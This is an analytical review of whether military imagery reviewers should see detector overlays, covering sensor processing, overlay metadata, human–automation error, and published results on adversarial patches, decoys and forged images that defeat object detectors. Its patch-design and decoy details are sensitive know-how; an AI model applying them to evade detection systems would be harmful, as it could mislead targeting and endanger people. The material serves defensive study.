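# Unannotated imagery versus machine-annotated overlays in military imagery review

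## What reviewers are shown: sensor data, pictures and overlays

Military imagery review means examining pictures from drones, aircraft and satellites to decide what they show, often before a commander approves a target. Reviewers once worked from the pictures alone, but increasingly, software annotates the pictures before reviewers see them. A *detector*, the program that finds and classifies objects, adds an *overlay* that can include boxes around vehicles, labels such as "truck", lines that trace where something has moved, and confidence scores.

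Opponents have reason to corrupt a detector's output. They can paint a vehicle with a pattern that makes the detector miss it, put up an inflatable launcher, feed a sensor false signals or edit the image file. Each of these is a *manipulation*, a deliberate change to the scene, the sensor's input or the file, meant to cause a wrong judgement. Armed forces rely on human reviewers to catch the detector's mistakes, and one proposed way to help is to show reviewers the "raw" imagery, so that the detector's marks cannot mislead them. However, detectors are used because there is more imagery than people can search, and a reviewer without marks may be slower and may also miss more.

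Which side is right depends partly on what a reviewer gets when the marks come off, and "raw" is a poor description of it.

### From the sensor to the screen

A drone may carry a video camera, a thermal camera and a radar. Strictly speaking, *raw sensor data* is what these instruments record before processing turns it into a viewable picture, and hardly anybody reviews this data. People usually use "raw" to mean *unannotated imagery*, a viewable picture that has gone through several processing steps but has no machine marks on it.

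The distance between sensor data and picture is greatest for radar. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) sends out pulses as the aircraft moves and records the echoes. The raw recording would look something like noise to a person, so every radar picture a reviewer sees has already been processed. A computer makes the picture by combining echoes from many points along the flight path, as though a single very long antenna had received them. One assumption in the calculation, for instance, is that the ground is still, so a moving vehicle comes out smeared or in the wrong place.

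The Motion Imagery Standards Board, which sets video standards for the US Defense Department, the US intelligence agencies and NATO, says that visible light and infrared "directly produce Images", while SAR and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) need a conversion first. Geometrically, this is fair, because a thermal camera has a lens that projects a scene onto a grid of sensing elements, as an ordinary camera does. But infrared is invisible, so every reading has to be given a visible tone. If a sensor distinguishes 16,384 levels and the screen shows 256 greys, spreading the levels evenly puts 64 of them in each grey, and the slightly warm bonnet of a truck may come out the same grey as the leaves around it. If the software stretches the contrast over a narrower band of temperatures, the bonnet becomes visible, but everything hotter than the band turns flat white. Neither picture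 is the true one, since each depends on a setting that a person or an algorithm chose before the reviewer saw it.

Compression then shrinks the picture for storage or for a radio link. Lossy methods discard detail, and they must discard more when the link is weak. The number of pixels that arrive doesn't measure how much a person can still make out. Fenimore, Irvine and colleagues (2007), in *Quantifying Interpretability for Motion Imagery*, related computed measures of image quality to users' own assessments of what they could interpret, so that designers could judge the whole chain from sensor to viewer.

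*The standard exchange of motion indicators by image-based trackers* (Randall and Antonisse, 2011) divides a tracker into five stages. The software conditions the image, detects motion in it, uses movement to join detections into short fragments, uses the object's appearance to join those fragments into longer tracks, and searches for networks among the tracks. An error at an early stage passes into every later one. This kind of tracker may miss the parked truck because it does not move. A detector that classifies shapes would be more likely to detect it.

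Where the detector runs also matters. *OGC Testbed-16* (Beaufays, Stanbridge and Smith, 2021), an engineering report for the Open Geospatial Consortium, which sets standards for map data, notes that modern platforms can extract a good deal of information from the raw collection and stream it along with the video. On such a platform, the detector may work from better imagery than the reviewer receives. With the boxes switched off, the reviewer then has less information than the detector had, and the two may disagree because of compression rather than judgement.

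Manipulation can enter at almost any step in this process. Paint and decoys change the scene before the sensor records it. A jammer interferes with the recording itself. A forger can edit the picture afterwards, or leave it alone and tamper with the detections. Every later step processes the result as if it were genuine, until a person sees it on screen and accepts it, rejects it or asks for another look.

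### Burned-in and separable marks

Software can put a box on a picture in two ways. It can overwrite the pixels, which produces a burned-in mark. The line and its label then replace the imagery beneath them, and no one who receives the file can recover it. Or the software can leave the picture unchanged and send the box's coordinates as separate data, which a viewing program uses to draw the box on top. The program can let reviewers turn off these separable marks. A reviewer who wants to see a picture without its burned-in marks needs an unannotated copy, which someone must have kept.

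Military formats have long allowed overlays to be stored separately from the image. For still images, *MIL-HDBK-1300A*, a US military handbook on the National Imagery Transmission Format, describes files that store each symbol separately, so that software can display or manipulate it without damaging the image. *History of NITFS*, from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which manages the format, describes version 2021.2 of the current profile as still having different segments for images, graphics and text.

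The relevant standard for video is MISB ST 0903, on "video moving target indicators". It began as a way to report things that appear to move, but its scope has since grown. The *Standards baseline* of stanag4609, which lists the editions an independent software project tests its code against, dates edition ST 0903.6 to 21 October 2021 and gives its content as detections, labels from machine learning, and tracks. The detections travel within the video stream as small packets of coded fields, and they are synchronised with the frames by the same mechanism that synchronises sound with pictures.

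A reviewer's screen may show only a coloured rectangle with a word above it, but the packet behind it can hold much more. ImpleoTV, a company that sells software for such video, lists the fields in *Supported MISB 903 (VMTI) tags*. Those for the whole frame give its time, number and size, the source sensor and the sensor's field of view. Those for each target give the centre and corners of a bounding box, a priority, a confidence level, colour, intensity, a location on the ground and an outline. A target can also have an object class drawn from a named vocabulary, a track with its velocity and the name of the algorithm that made it, and an *image chip*, a small crop of the picture around the detection.

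Two of the MISB 0903 fields hold the number of targets detected in the frame and the number reported. ImpleoTV's *MISB 0903 Converter Library Version 2.0.7* explains that the reported number is what remains after culling, which is used where bandwidth limits how many targets a system can send. In the sample packet in ImpleoTV's *Getting started with MISB 0903*, the detected count is 28 and the reported count is 1. The packet is an illustration for programmers, not data from a mission, but it shows that a valid stream can put one box on the screen when the detector found 28 targets. The reviewer can't know this unless the viewing program displays both counts.

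Tracks involve more interpretation than boxes do. To turn detections into tracks, Beaufays and colleagues predicted each object's next position from its speed and bearing and looked for a detection nearby. If there was none, because something blocked the view or the detector failed, the program kept the track open for a while in case the object reappeared. A wider search radius handled turns and acceleration better but risked confusing two vehicles. Very short tracks were probably false and could be deleted, although the researchers warn that an outlier is not necessarily a false detection. Finally, the program smoothed the line and filled in the gaps. This was a demonstration, not a fielded system, but any tracker faces the same choices, and a clean line across a road may pass through places where the vehicle was never detected.

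*Real-time application of digital watermarking to embed tactical metadata* (2009) describes a persistent problem with drone video, in which data sent on separate channels gets lost or falls out of sync with the imagery. If the box marking a moving car lags by half a second, it appears on the empty road behind the car. The remedy in the paper's title, digital watermarking, hides the data in the video itself so that the two stay together.

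Even when a format stores annotations separately from the imagery, the reviewer may not be able to turn them off. According to ImpleoTV's *VMTI (MISB 0903.X)*, the company's player draws detections on both the video and the map whenever the stream contains them, and the help page describes a setting that turns them off on the map. Other programs will differ. Once someone takes a screenshot for a briefing slide, any marks on the screen become part of the image and can't be turned off.

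### Four errors a reviewer might catch

Whether it helps to take the marks away depends on what has gone wrong underneath them.

A *hidden target* is one that is present but that the detector has not reported. The overlay is blank at that spot, just as it is over an empty field. Blank ground can mean that the detector examined the place and found nothing, that it found something but scored it too low to display, that the system dropped the detection to save bandwidth, or that an opponent has defeated the detector. The reviewer cannot tell from the overlay which of these happened. The only evidence left is in the pixels, and any boxes elsewhere in the frame compete with them for attention.

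A *mislabelled object* still has a box around it, so the reviewer looks in the right place even if a rocket launcher is labelled "truck" or a bus is labelled "launcher". The screen generally doesn't show how close the decision was. The ST 0903 field list appears to allow several object classes per target, each with its own confidence, so a stream could include the second most likely class, but a single word with "87%" beside it doesn't show that there was one. The percentage is also the detector's own estimate, and a manipulation that changes the label can raise the score too. For this kind of error, the reviewer needs a clear view of what is inside the box more than a picture without boxes.

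A *false object* is the reverse of a hidden target: a report of something that is not there. Some are easy to rule out, such as the video glitches Beaufays and colleagues mention, which a detector mistakes for an object but a person can see are nothing. A *decoy*, a false object built to be taken for a real target, is harder to rule out because the overlay's box contains something that looks like a tank. The overlay reinforces the mistake and leaves out evidence that might count against it, such as a hull that never warms up or the absence of wheel marks leading to the spot. Removing the overlay removes that reinforcement, but the decoy still looks like a tank.

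If someone alters the pixels in a file before detection, both the picture and the overlay become unreliable. The detector works from the altered image, so its boxes agree with the forgery, and a reviewer who turns them off still sees the forged picture. The ST 0903 field list begins with a checksum, but a plain checksum guards against accidental corruption, and anyone able to rewrite the data can compute a new one. A record of where the file has been helps, as does a second image from another source. When the marks are stored separately from the video, an intruder can also delete a single target from the metadata and leave the video untouched. Only in that case is the unannotated picture fully sound while the overlay is false.

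The argument for removing marks is strongest for hidden targets, and it weakens the more the picture itself is deceptive, rather than only the detector's output.

### Hits, misses and two ways of leaning on a machine

Signal detection theory provides the terms for counting such errors. When a target is present, an observer (a program or a person) scores a *hit* by reporting it and a *miss* by failing to report it. When no target is present, reporting one is a *false alarm* and not reporting one is a correct rejection. The hit rate *H* is the share of real targets reported, and the false-alarm rate *F* is the share of target-free cases in which the observer reported a target.

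Neither rate means much alone, because an observer can buy hits with false alarms by reporting more readily. The usual measure of the underlying ability to tell targets from non-targets is

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*),

where *z* converts a proportion into a distance, in standard deviations, from the middle of a normal curve. To take invented figures, one detector finds 80% of targets with a false-alarm rate of 10%, and another finds 90% with a rate of 20%. Both have a *d′* of about 2.1. The second is no better at telling tanks from tractors; its threshold is lower.

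Studies of deception need to define what counts as the signal. A reviewer who reports an inflatable tank as a real one has made a false alarm in the search for tanks and a miss in the search for manipulation. A study can report excellent hit rates for the first search without reporting any for the second.

Thresholds also affect how people behave around the machine. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) use Meyer's earlier distinction between *reliance*, which is assuming that all is well and looking elsewhere while the alert is silent, and *compliance*, which is stopping other work to respond when it sounds. Misses by the machine reduce reliance, and false alarms reduce compliance.

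Their experiment had 39 student pilots fly a simulated drone, search the ground picture for small camouflaged targets and monitor a set of gauges for ten failures. One group had no alerts, another had perfect alerts, a third had alerts with three false alarms and one miss, and a fourth had alerts with three misses and one false alarm. When the workload was low, everyone caught every failure. When it was high, pilots with no aid caught 92%, those with the miss-prone alerts 58%, and those with the false-alarm-prone alerts 42%. The last group took an average of 16 seconds to glance at the gauges after an alert, against 4.5 seconds for pilots with perfect alerts. Pilots with miss-prone alerts stared at the gauges and found 61% of the camouflaged targets, against 89% for pilots with no aid, though the differences between groups on that task were not statistically firm.

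A poor aid can leave a busy person worse off than no aid. This result can be applied to overlays with some caution, because the alerts were sounds about the health of the aircraft's systems rather than boxes on a picture. The pilots also knew which way the alerts tended to err, and no opponent was choosing when they would fail.

Reliance and compliance can both be excessive in imagery review. *Attention narrowing* means looking mainly where the marks are and searching the rest of the picture less. It makes reviewers miss hidden targets, and experiments with drone operators and image readers have tested for it directly. *Automation bias* means accepting a machine's output without enough checking. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, gives it a wider military definition, as over-reliance on an automated system, or handing it too much of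 one's thinking, "even in the face of contradictory evidence". Attention narrowing concerns where people look, while automation bias concerns what they believe once they have looked. A reviewer can look directly at a box and still accept the wrong label, or may distrust every label and still never check the treeline. An instruction to "check the boxes carefully" addresses automation bias but could well make attention narrowing worse.

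### When two checks are not independent

A human reviewer is placed after a detector in the hope that the two will fail on different cases. The following arithmetic, which uses only invented figures, shows how much depends on this.

Suppose manipulation fools the detector in 10% of the cases where an opponent attempts it, and a reviewer working alone misses 20% of the same cases. If the errors are independent, both fail in 0.10 × 0.20 = 2% of cases. But if the overlay influences the reviewer, so that they miss 60% of the cases the detector gets wrong, both fail in 0.10 × 0.60 = 6%. Joint failures triple even though the detector's accuracy and the reviewer's unaided skill are unchanged. In general, the probability that both fail is the probability that the detector fails times the probability that the reviewer fails *given that the detector has failed*, which cannot be determined from the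 reviewer's average score.

The errors of people and software are not necessarily independent, even when neither is given the other's answer. Fog, shadow and too few pixels make images harder for both to interpret, so they tend to make errors on the same images. Patterns that fool a detector but look bizarre to a person reduce this overlap.

The tripling applies only to the 10% of manipulated cases that the detector gets wrong, so it doesn't by itself make a case against overlays. In the other 90%, the detector's marks may help. Suppose they cut the reviewer's misses there from 20% to 5%. Then a reviewer with the overlay misses 0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 10.5% of all manipulated cases, compared with 20% for the same person working alone. If the reviewer's word is final, the overlay is well worth having. An organisation can reach the 2% miss rate only if it collects separate judgements from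 the detector and from a person who has not seen its marks, and follows up whenever either finds something wrong. That takes time, and it sends every false alarm from either one for a second look.

The detector's failure rate, moreover, is partly in the opponent's hands. An opponent who has studied the detector may fool it half the time.

| Detector fooled in | Both fail, errors independent | Both fail, overlay misleads reviewer | Reviewer misses, no overlay | Reviewer misses, with overlay |
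|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of cases | 2% | 6% | 20% | 10.5% |
| 50% of cases | 10% | 30% | 20% | 32.5% |

On these figures, the overlay stops helping the reviewer once manipulation fools the detector in more than about 27% of cases. A test on ordinary scenery, where the detector rarely fails, would show a clear advantage for the overlay and would not reveal this threshold.

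## Adversarial patches in overhead imagery: what a person can see

An overlay that helps reviewers when its detector works well can harm their performance if an opponent makes the detector fail often. The most studied way to cause such failures is the *adversarial patch*, a printed or painted pattern designed to make a detector miss or misclassify an object. A typical patch is a small, colourful abstract design on an aircraft's wing or a truck's roof, and a person can still see the aircraft or truck as clearly as before. Unannotated imagery should therefore be more effective against patches than against any other manipulation an opponent might try, provided that someone looks at the right part of the image.

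### Why software misses what a person can see

A detector gives each region of a picture a score for how likely it is to contain an object, and draws a box only where the score passes a threshold. It computes the score from many small visual features, whose weights it learned from labelled pictures. These need not be the features a person would use. Some odd combinations of colour and edge lower the score sharply, and training doesn't correct this because such combinations hardly ever occur in the training pictures. A patch packs these features into a small area, where they outweigh the evidence from wings, tail and shadow. A person recognises an aircraft by its overall shape and where it stands, which a coloured square on the fuselage doesn't change.

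*Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) examined which pixels drove the software's output when a vehicle had a patterned decal on its roof. The decal weakened the evidence for a vehicle in the pixels beneath it and did not draw the software's response towards itself. A successful patch of this kind can therefore leave the overlay blank, with no stray mark to arouse suspicion.

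### Tests on image files

Researchers usually report these tests in *average precision* (AP). Precision is the share of a detector's boxes that are right, and recall is its hit rate. AP summarises the trade-off between the two over all thresholds, and a perfect score is 100%.

*Adversarial Patch Camouflage Against Aerial Detection* (Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues, 2020) describes an early test on aircraft by a team from the Dutch research organisation TNO, the Dutch defence ministry and three universities. The team cut satellite and Google Earth images into tiles, used 2,200 tiles to develop their patches and tested them on another 850. The detector was YOLOv2, an early member of a widely used family. Covering part of an aircraft with anything makes it harder to detect, so the team compared each patch with a square of random noise of the same size. They counted the detector's output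 on the untouched tiles as correct, which sets the starting score at 100% by definition.

A patch one fifth as wide and high as the aircraft's box, or 4% of its area, lowered AP to 5.6%, while the noise square alone lowered it to 52.3%. A patch covering 1% of the box gave clearer evidence that the pattern itself matters, with an AP of 37.8% against 94.0% for noise. A patch beside the aircraft worked much less well (83.3% against 99.0%), and so did a less colourful version. The team added the patches digitally and had not yet put a printed one on a real aircraft.

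Adhikari and colleagues also describe the workflow such a patch would exploit, in which software searches the imagery and an operator confirms or rejects its detections. The operator never sees an aircraft that the software misses. Turning off the boxes doesn't help, because nobody opens the image. An unannotated image helps a reviewer only if the choice of images to review does not depend on the detector.

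Lian, Mei and colleagues (2022) compared ten detectors, again on aircraft, in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection*. Their abstract reports that AP dropped by up to 87.86%, and by up to 85.48% when the patch was developed on a different detector. Both figures match the difference between YOLOv2's AP with a noise patch and its AP with the adversarial patch, which were 94.19% and 6.33% in the first case. Other detectors lost less AP. The table gives the AP that remained when the researchers had full knowledge of the detector they attacked.

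| Detector | Noise on aircraft | Patch on aircraft | Patch beside aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 94.2% | 6.3% | 20.7% |
| SSD | 75.7% | 25.1% | 44.6% |
| Faster R-CNN | 81.4% | 32.9% | 30.3% |
| YOLOv3 | 95.1% | 59.2% | 64.5% |
| YOLOv5 (five sizes) | 94.9–96.7% | 63.6–83.9% | 39.4–62.7% |
| Swin Transformer | 89.1% | 73.6% | 57.9% |

The two newest detectors, in the last two rows, lost more performance to a patch beside the aircraft than to one on it. A patch beside the aircraft is also harder for a reviewer to recognize, because a patterned panel on the tarmac could pass for ground equipment and the aircraft itself looks unaltered.

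### Printed patches

*A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2022) reviews 69 publications and lists the usual reasons a patch fails once it is printed: printers shift the colours, light and shadow distort the pattern, and a flat patch works only from certain viewpoints.

Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, tested printed patches on a property in the Californian desert. They fixed patches about 1.2 m square to a Jeep, laid others along its route and filmed it from a drone, mostly from about 120 m up. The patches were meant to make a detector report false objects on the patch and miss real ones nearby. This worked well when the patches were added digitally to images. For one of the four detectors, the smaller patch cut mean average precision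 from 0.71 to 0.14, while an unoptimised patch of the same size left it at 0.71. In 22 video sequences, however, the researchers found no frame in which a printed patch worked as intended.

The team suspects that the printed patch failed because of its scale. A patch 160 pixels wide covers 48 m of ground in satellite imagery with 30 cm pixels, and the printed version was about one fortieth of that width. In a test on image files, shrinking the patch to 89.5% of its size removed its effect. Close-up phone photographs of the prints still caused false detections, so the prints themselves were not defective. But the team had modest computing resources, judged some results by eye and prepared only one of its patches to tolerate changes in size, so a better-equipped opponent might do better. Lian and colleagues report more success with model aircraft photographed from various angles and distances,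 but their evidence is mostly example pictures, which don't provide a failure rate.

Results from 2026 have not settled the matter. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) tested patches on image files. A patch on the car roof cut the mean AP of YOLOv3 from 56.2% to 6.0%, while a random patch cut it to 20.0%. They also include a table for printed patches filmed from about 40 m and 60 m, in which the detector's average score fell to between 20% and 75% of its usual value. The table's caption cites a 2022 study by Du and colleagues, so these figures may not come from a new test. A lower average score also doesn't show how many cars the detector missed.

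Shrestha and colleagues applied stricter conditions, limiting the design to colours their printer could reproduce, the size of a flat panel on a vehicle and detail coarse enough to survive at altitude. They compared every decal with a control of the same size. The adversarial decal raised each of the four detectors' failure rates by at most 2.6 percentage points over the control. Most of the apparent success against detectors came from having any object on the roof. The decals had a larger net effect, up to 12 points, on some programs that label every pixel of a scene. Outdoors, printed decals had no detectable effect, but the trial could rule out only rates above 13.3%, so it could not rule out the 12.1% predicted by the simulation.

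Patterned clothing may be more of a threat. *VFACamou* (2026) describes a printed long-sleeved shirt and trousers, worn by a person filmed outdoors from a drone. The paper claims that the clothes remained effective against several detectors, including the fairly recent YOLOv8, as pose, angle and distance changed. Because clothing surrounds its wearer, some of the pattern is visible from most directions, which isn't true of a flat sheet on a roof.

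These tests give no reliable estimate of how often a patch would defeat a fielded detector. The large effects come mainly from tests on image files and older software, and printed patches on vehicles seen from altitude have often had little effect. If real failure rates are that low, an overlay's everyday benefits could easily outweigh the harm from patches. But an opponent who captured a copy of the detector and had time to rehearse could defeat it more often than a university team testing on one Jeep.

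### Heat and radar

A thermal camera records emitted heat, so a pattern of printed colours has little effect on its image. *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) notes that patterns designed for visible light do not carry over directly to hot or cold materials. According to *AdvDyn* (2026), existing thermal patches have blurred edges and drifting temperatures. It proposes a panel that electrically adjusts how strongly it radiates, without changing temperature, so that its pattern can adapt to the surroundings.

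A coloured print on a wing might remove the detection box from the daylight image but leave it on the thermal one. A reviewer who has both images can see this difference, which is a better clue than either image alone. A thermal patch might appear in an unannotated infrared image as unexpected light and dark areas. But warm engines, wet metal and recent shade also leave odd markings, and a reviewer could easily mistake the patch for one of those.

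Against radar, an opponent can use corner reflectors, which are metal plates joined at right angles that return a strong echo and appear as bright points. In *SAIPAS*, Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025) simulated placing four of them on and around a target. The simulated attacker had full knowledge of the recognition software but did not know the direction from which the radar would look, and fooled the software 69.1% of the time. They say that such attacks have so far been evaluated only in simulation and that no one has validated one in flight.

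They also observe that people find radar pictures hard to read, so the attacker has less need to be subtle and the victim probably depends on software. This weakens the case for removing the machine's marks. An unannotated radar picture would show the attacker's extra bright points, but a tank also appears largely as a cluster of bright points, and a reviewer may not be able to tell which ones belong to it. An ordinary photograph of the same place would probably help more.

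### What reviewers would notice, and what they would make of it

A reviewer who sees only the unannotated picture can find and report an aircraft hidden from the detector without learning that the detector was deceived. Nobody then checks the other images in which the detector found nothing. To notice the failure, the reviewer needs to see the picture and the overlay together, showing an aircraft with no box on it. Reviewers also need the overlay to notice false detections like those Hartnett and colleagues produced on image files, because a crowd of boxes on one flat square is strange enough to investigate.

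People readily notice conspicuous patches when asked to look for them. *Generating Adversarial yet Inconspicuous Patches with a Single Image* (2020) collected 102 answer sheets from people who judged whether pictures contained a synthetic patch. They reported one in 93.6% of pictures with a well-known garish design and 89.9% of those with a second type, but in only 37.0% of pictures with a patch made to blend into its background. They also reported patches in 12.2% of natural pictures. Treating these pooled percentages as hit and false-alarm rates gives a *d′* of about 2.7 for the garish design and 0.8 for the blended one.

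How much of a conspicuous patch a reviewer can see depends on how much ground each pixel covers. In one set-up that Shrestha and colleagues describe, a decal 2 m across at 5.6 cm per pixel spans about 36 pixels. That is enough to show a patterned panel, although each pixel blends about seven side-by-side elements of the printed design. At 30 cm per pixel, the same decal would be under seven pixels wide and would look like a discoloured spot on a car about 15 pixels long. Blur removes the same detail from the detector's input, so a patch too faint for a person to notice is often too faint to work. The exception is when the detector runs on the aircraft and the reviewer receives a compressed copy. The pattern can then defeat the detector with detail that is missing from the reviewer's copy, though the reviewer may still recognise the car.

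Recognising the pattern's purpose is harder than seeing the pattern. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2018) reports experiments that support the conclusion in its title. Participants were told that a machine had given surprising answers to the pictures, and they had to work out what those answers were, in most experiments by choosing from a set of labels. A military reviewer gets no such warning or labels. A bright square on a truck could be a tarpaulin, a repair or a panel that identifies the vehicle to friendly aircraft. Briefing reviewers on what patches look like should help, at least until the designs change.

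Some designers make patches look natural so that people will not question them. *Diffusion to Confusion* (2023) surveyed 114 people on how natural its patches looked, and some preferred the generated patches to real images. *Patch of Invisibility* (2023) had 40 people rate patches for naturalness from 1 to 7. Neither survey measured whether anyone would spot a patch in use, and an image that looks natural on a T-shirt may look out of place on a tailplane. In a more worrying aerial example, cited by Shrestha and colleagues, Deng and colleagues made a patch look like rust. Even at high resolution, a reviewer would see a rusty vehicle and have no reason to suspect manipulation. They would still see the vehicle, though, so the patch hides the manipulation from them more than it hides the target.

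An unannotated image helps a reviewer less when a patch changes an object's label. Adhikari and colleagues mention work by Aurdal and colleagues, whose patches made a classifier label military vessels as civilian. To correct that label, a reviewer has to know ships and have enough pixels to make out the structures on deck.

Changes too small to see are a different problem, because they alter pixel values only slightly and usually require access to the image file. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) describes a survey that used a shift of up to 8 steps on a scale of 255 as its example of a highly altered image. In a study for *IAP* (2025), 28 people with a background in machine learning compared clean and patched versions of the same picture side by side. They identified the patched one 4.2% of the time, against 94.5% for a rival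 patch. Guessing at random among the four possible answers would have been right 25% of the time, so the low rate suggests that most people thought both versions were clean.

Attacks meant to be invisible can leave visible flaws. *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight* (2019) notes that this happens when an attack has to fool robust software reliably. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) found that even small adversarial changes raised the error rate of people who saw pictures only briefly. The researchers also tested the same changes flipped top to bottom and concluded that the particular pattern, not just the added noise, affected human vision. A reviewer who can study an image for a minute is less likely to be misled than one who must decide at a glance.

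Removing the boxes would not expose this kind of change at any resolution. The aircraft would remain visible unless the intruder had also erased it. Comparing the file with a trusted original could reveal the tampering.

### Using software to find the patches

An organisation can also train a second detector to search for patches. Van Etten (2022), in *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery*, pasted ten published patches onto satellite images and trained a detector to find them. On 1,029 test images, the detector achieved an F1 score of 0.999. F1 combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), so a score this close to 1 means almost no missed patches and almost no false alarms. The test was easy, however, because the detector had trained on the same ten patterns.

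Van Etten then made 24 new patches for buses, cars, trucks and vans in drone imagery, trained a patch detector on ten of them and tested it on all 24. The patch detector found the patches with a mean F1 of 0.68. The vehicle detector scored 0.38 on the patched vehicles, down from 0.55 without patches. In many cases the patch revealed a vehicle it was supposed to hide. Larger and more opaque patches hid vehicles better but were easier to find.

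Two black-and-white patches almost escaped detection, with F1 scores of 0.13 and 0.12. Van Etten suggests that they differed too much from the coloured patches used in training. Six others with "gray" in their names scored between 0.61 and 0.89, so the lack of colour probably doesn't fully explain the low scores. A person looking at the same images doesn't need a library of known patches, because they can still recognise a truck with a grey pattern on it.

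False alarms are the other difficulty. *You Cannot Easily Catch Me* (2021) reports that a simple classifier could separate patched from clean images with 90% accuracy, in a test with equal numbers of each. If its error rate were the same for both kinds, and 10 images in a batch of 10,000 contained a patch, it would find nine of them and wrongly flag 999 clean images. The paper also presents a patch designed to be harder for such classifiers to detect, and an opponent could design one too.

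Software can examine every image, including those in which the first detector found nothing, which reviewers cannot do. Adhikari and colleagues were developing a system that would flag possible patches for an operator to judge. Woo and Lee suggest looking for inconsistencies across video frames, since a patch may suppress detection of a vehicle in some frames and leave unusual responses in others. Both use machine output to direct human attention, so they add marks to the reviewer's picture, and too many false marks would make reviewers less likely to act on them.

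### The missing experiment

A non-exhaustive search in October 2026 found no preprint describing an experiment in which people reviewed manipulated imagery with and without a detector's output. Armed forces may have run such trials without publishing them. Without that direct test, the claim that unannotated imagery helps reviewers catch adversarial patches is an inference from two separate facts: software misses some objects that people can see, and people notice some patches when told to look for them.

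Participants in the studies of human perception judged whether a picture contained a patch, whether it looked natural, or what label a machine had given it. None of them had to search a large scene for aircraft under time pressure while an empty overlay suggested that there was nothing to find, so the studies cannot show how well people would perform that task.

A direct test would give trained image readers comparable scenes with and without the overlay, and perhaps a third set in which they commit to a judgement before the overlay appears. Patches would have to be rare, since people who expect one in every second picture search differently. The detector should be right in most scenes, so that the test can measure what readers lose without the overlay. The researchers would also need to score separately whether the reader reported the aircraft and whether the reader realised that someone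 had tried to hide it.

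## Decoys and forged satellite images: when the picture itself misleads

An adversarial patch can hide a truck from a detector, but a person who looks at the right part of the unannotated image can usually still see it. Decoys and forged images can mislead the person too. They remain in view when the reviewer turns off the overlay, and catching them usually takes evidence from outside the image.

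### Kosovo: dummy tanks and disputed counts

In the spring of 1999, NATO aircraft attacked Yugoslav forces in Kosovo for 78 days. Dummies fooled the aircrews even though no detection software was drawing boxes around tanks for them. The Los Angeles Times (1999) reported in July that many of the supposedly damaged tanks were wood draped with plastic sheeting. The Independent's *Liberation Of Kosovo* also describes fake guns and painted roads. From several kilometres up, a pilot sees little more than a tank's outline, which is cheap to copy in wood.

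In a 2019 account for NDU Press, a NATO pilot recalls that decoys multiplied as the war went on. The pilot also describes Yugoslav forces driving between villages in civilian vehicles, which NATO's rules protected from attack. Those vehicles were real, so even a perfect image would have shown a civilian vehicle.

The loss figures disagree so widely that it is hard to say how much the decoys achieved. NATO first claimed to have disabled 150 of about 400 Yugoslav tanks in Kosovo, then cut the figure to 110. In the table below, the first two rows come from Democracy Now!'s *Serbian Historian Responds to Pentagon Report* and the third from *Liberation Of Kosovo*.

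| Source of the count | Tanks | Armoured personnel carriers | Artillery |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Shelton, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs | about 120 | about 220 | up to 450, with mortars |
| US Air Force document obtained by Newsweek | 14 | 18 | 20 |
| General Pavkovic, for the Yugoslav Third Army | 7 | 3 | 13 anti-tank guns and other artillery |

The gap between 120 and 14 is not a reliable count of decoys. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Newsweek and the 14 Tanks*, Newsweek had a working draft by one part of the assessment team, based on data gathered in July 1999. The magazine's *True Blue* denies that anyone suppressed the draft. The magazine belongs to an association that supports the US Air Force, so it is hardly neutral, but its point about the draft is fair, because inspectors who arrive weeks later can count only what is still there.

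In NATO's own survey, The Independent reported, 35 experts visited 429 locations, interviewed witnesses and examined 181 reported strikes on tanks and self-propelled guns. They confirmed 26 destroyed vehicles on site and accepted another 67 on the evidence of several sources. Of the other 88 reported strikes, 19 were duplicates, 60 could not be confirmed and 9 had hit decoys. General John Corley, who led the team, argued that armies clear the battlefield after an attack, so a missing wreck doesn't prove a miss.

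Confirmed decoys therefore account for 5% of the reported strikes. The share would be 38% if all 60 unconfirmed strikes had also hit decoys. Some may have, since a burnt wooden frame would leave inspectors even less to find than a tank would. Neither figure measures how often a decoy fooled the person looking at it. That would require knowing how many decoys the aircrews saw, recognised and left alone, which the survey did not cover because it started from reported hits.

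### Ukraine: wooden rocket launchers

In August 2022 the Washington Post reported that Ukrainian forces had built wooden decoys of their US-supplied rocket launchers, including the truck-mounted HIMARS. Through a Russian drone's camera, the decoys could be indistinguishable from real launchers. The drones sent the decoys' positions to ships in the Black Sea armed with Kalibr cruise missiles, and a senior Ukrainian official said the decoys drew at least ten of these missiles within a few weeks. The newspaper's reporters had seen photographs of the decoys, but the missile count comes only from the official.

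What the wooden decoys imitated probably mattered as much as how well they were built. The official compared a rocket battery to a "VIP target". A real launcher can fire and drive away within minutes, so an analyst who waits for a second look may lose it. A decoy of something valuable and mobile exploits this pressure to decide quickly, which analysts would face whether or not software had drawn a box around the object.

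Russia's defence ministry was reporting destroyed HIMARS launchers almost daily, and Ukrainska Pravda's *Destroy me quickly* (2024) quotes a US diplomat as saying that the Russians had claimed more hits than there were launchers in Ukraine. Decoys could explain the excess, but so could double counting or made-up claims. Ukraine's General Staff refused to discuss its decoys with the newspaper, so the public record doesn't show how many worked.

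### What can give a decoy away

Armies say little about how they recognise decoys, but the differences between decoys and real equipment suggest what to look for. A truck that has just driven has a warm engine and warm tyres, while a wooden decoy stays close to air temperature. Steel returns a stronger radar echo than timber. Heavy vehicles leave ruts, and their crews come and go with fuel and ammunition. A launcher that hasn't moved in two weeks of satellite passes is suspicious, because the crew of a real one has good reason to keep moving it.

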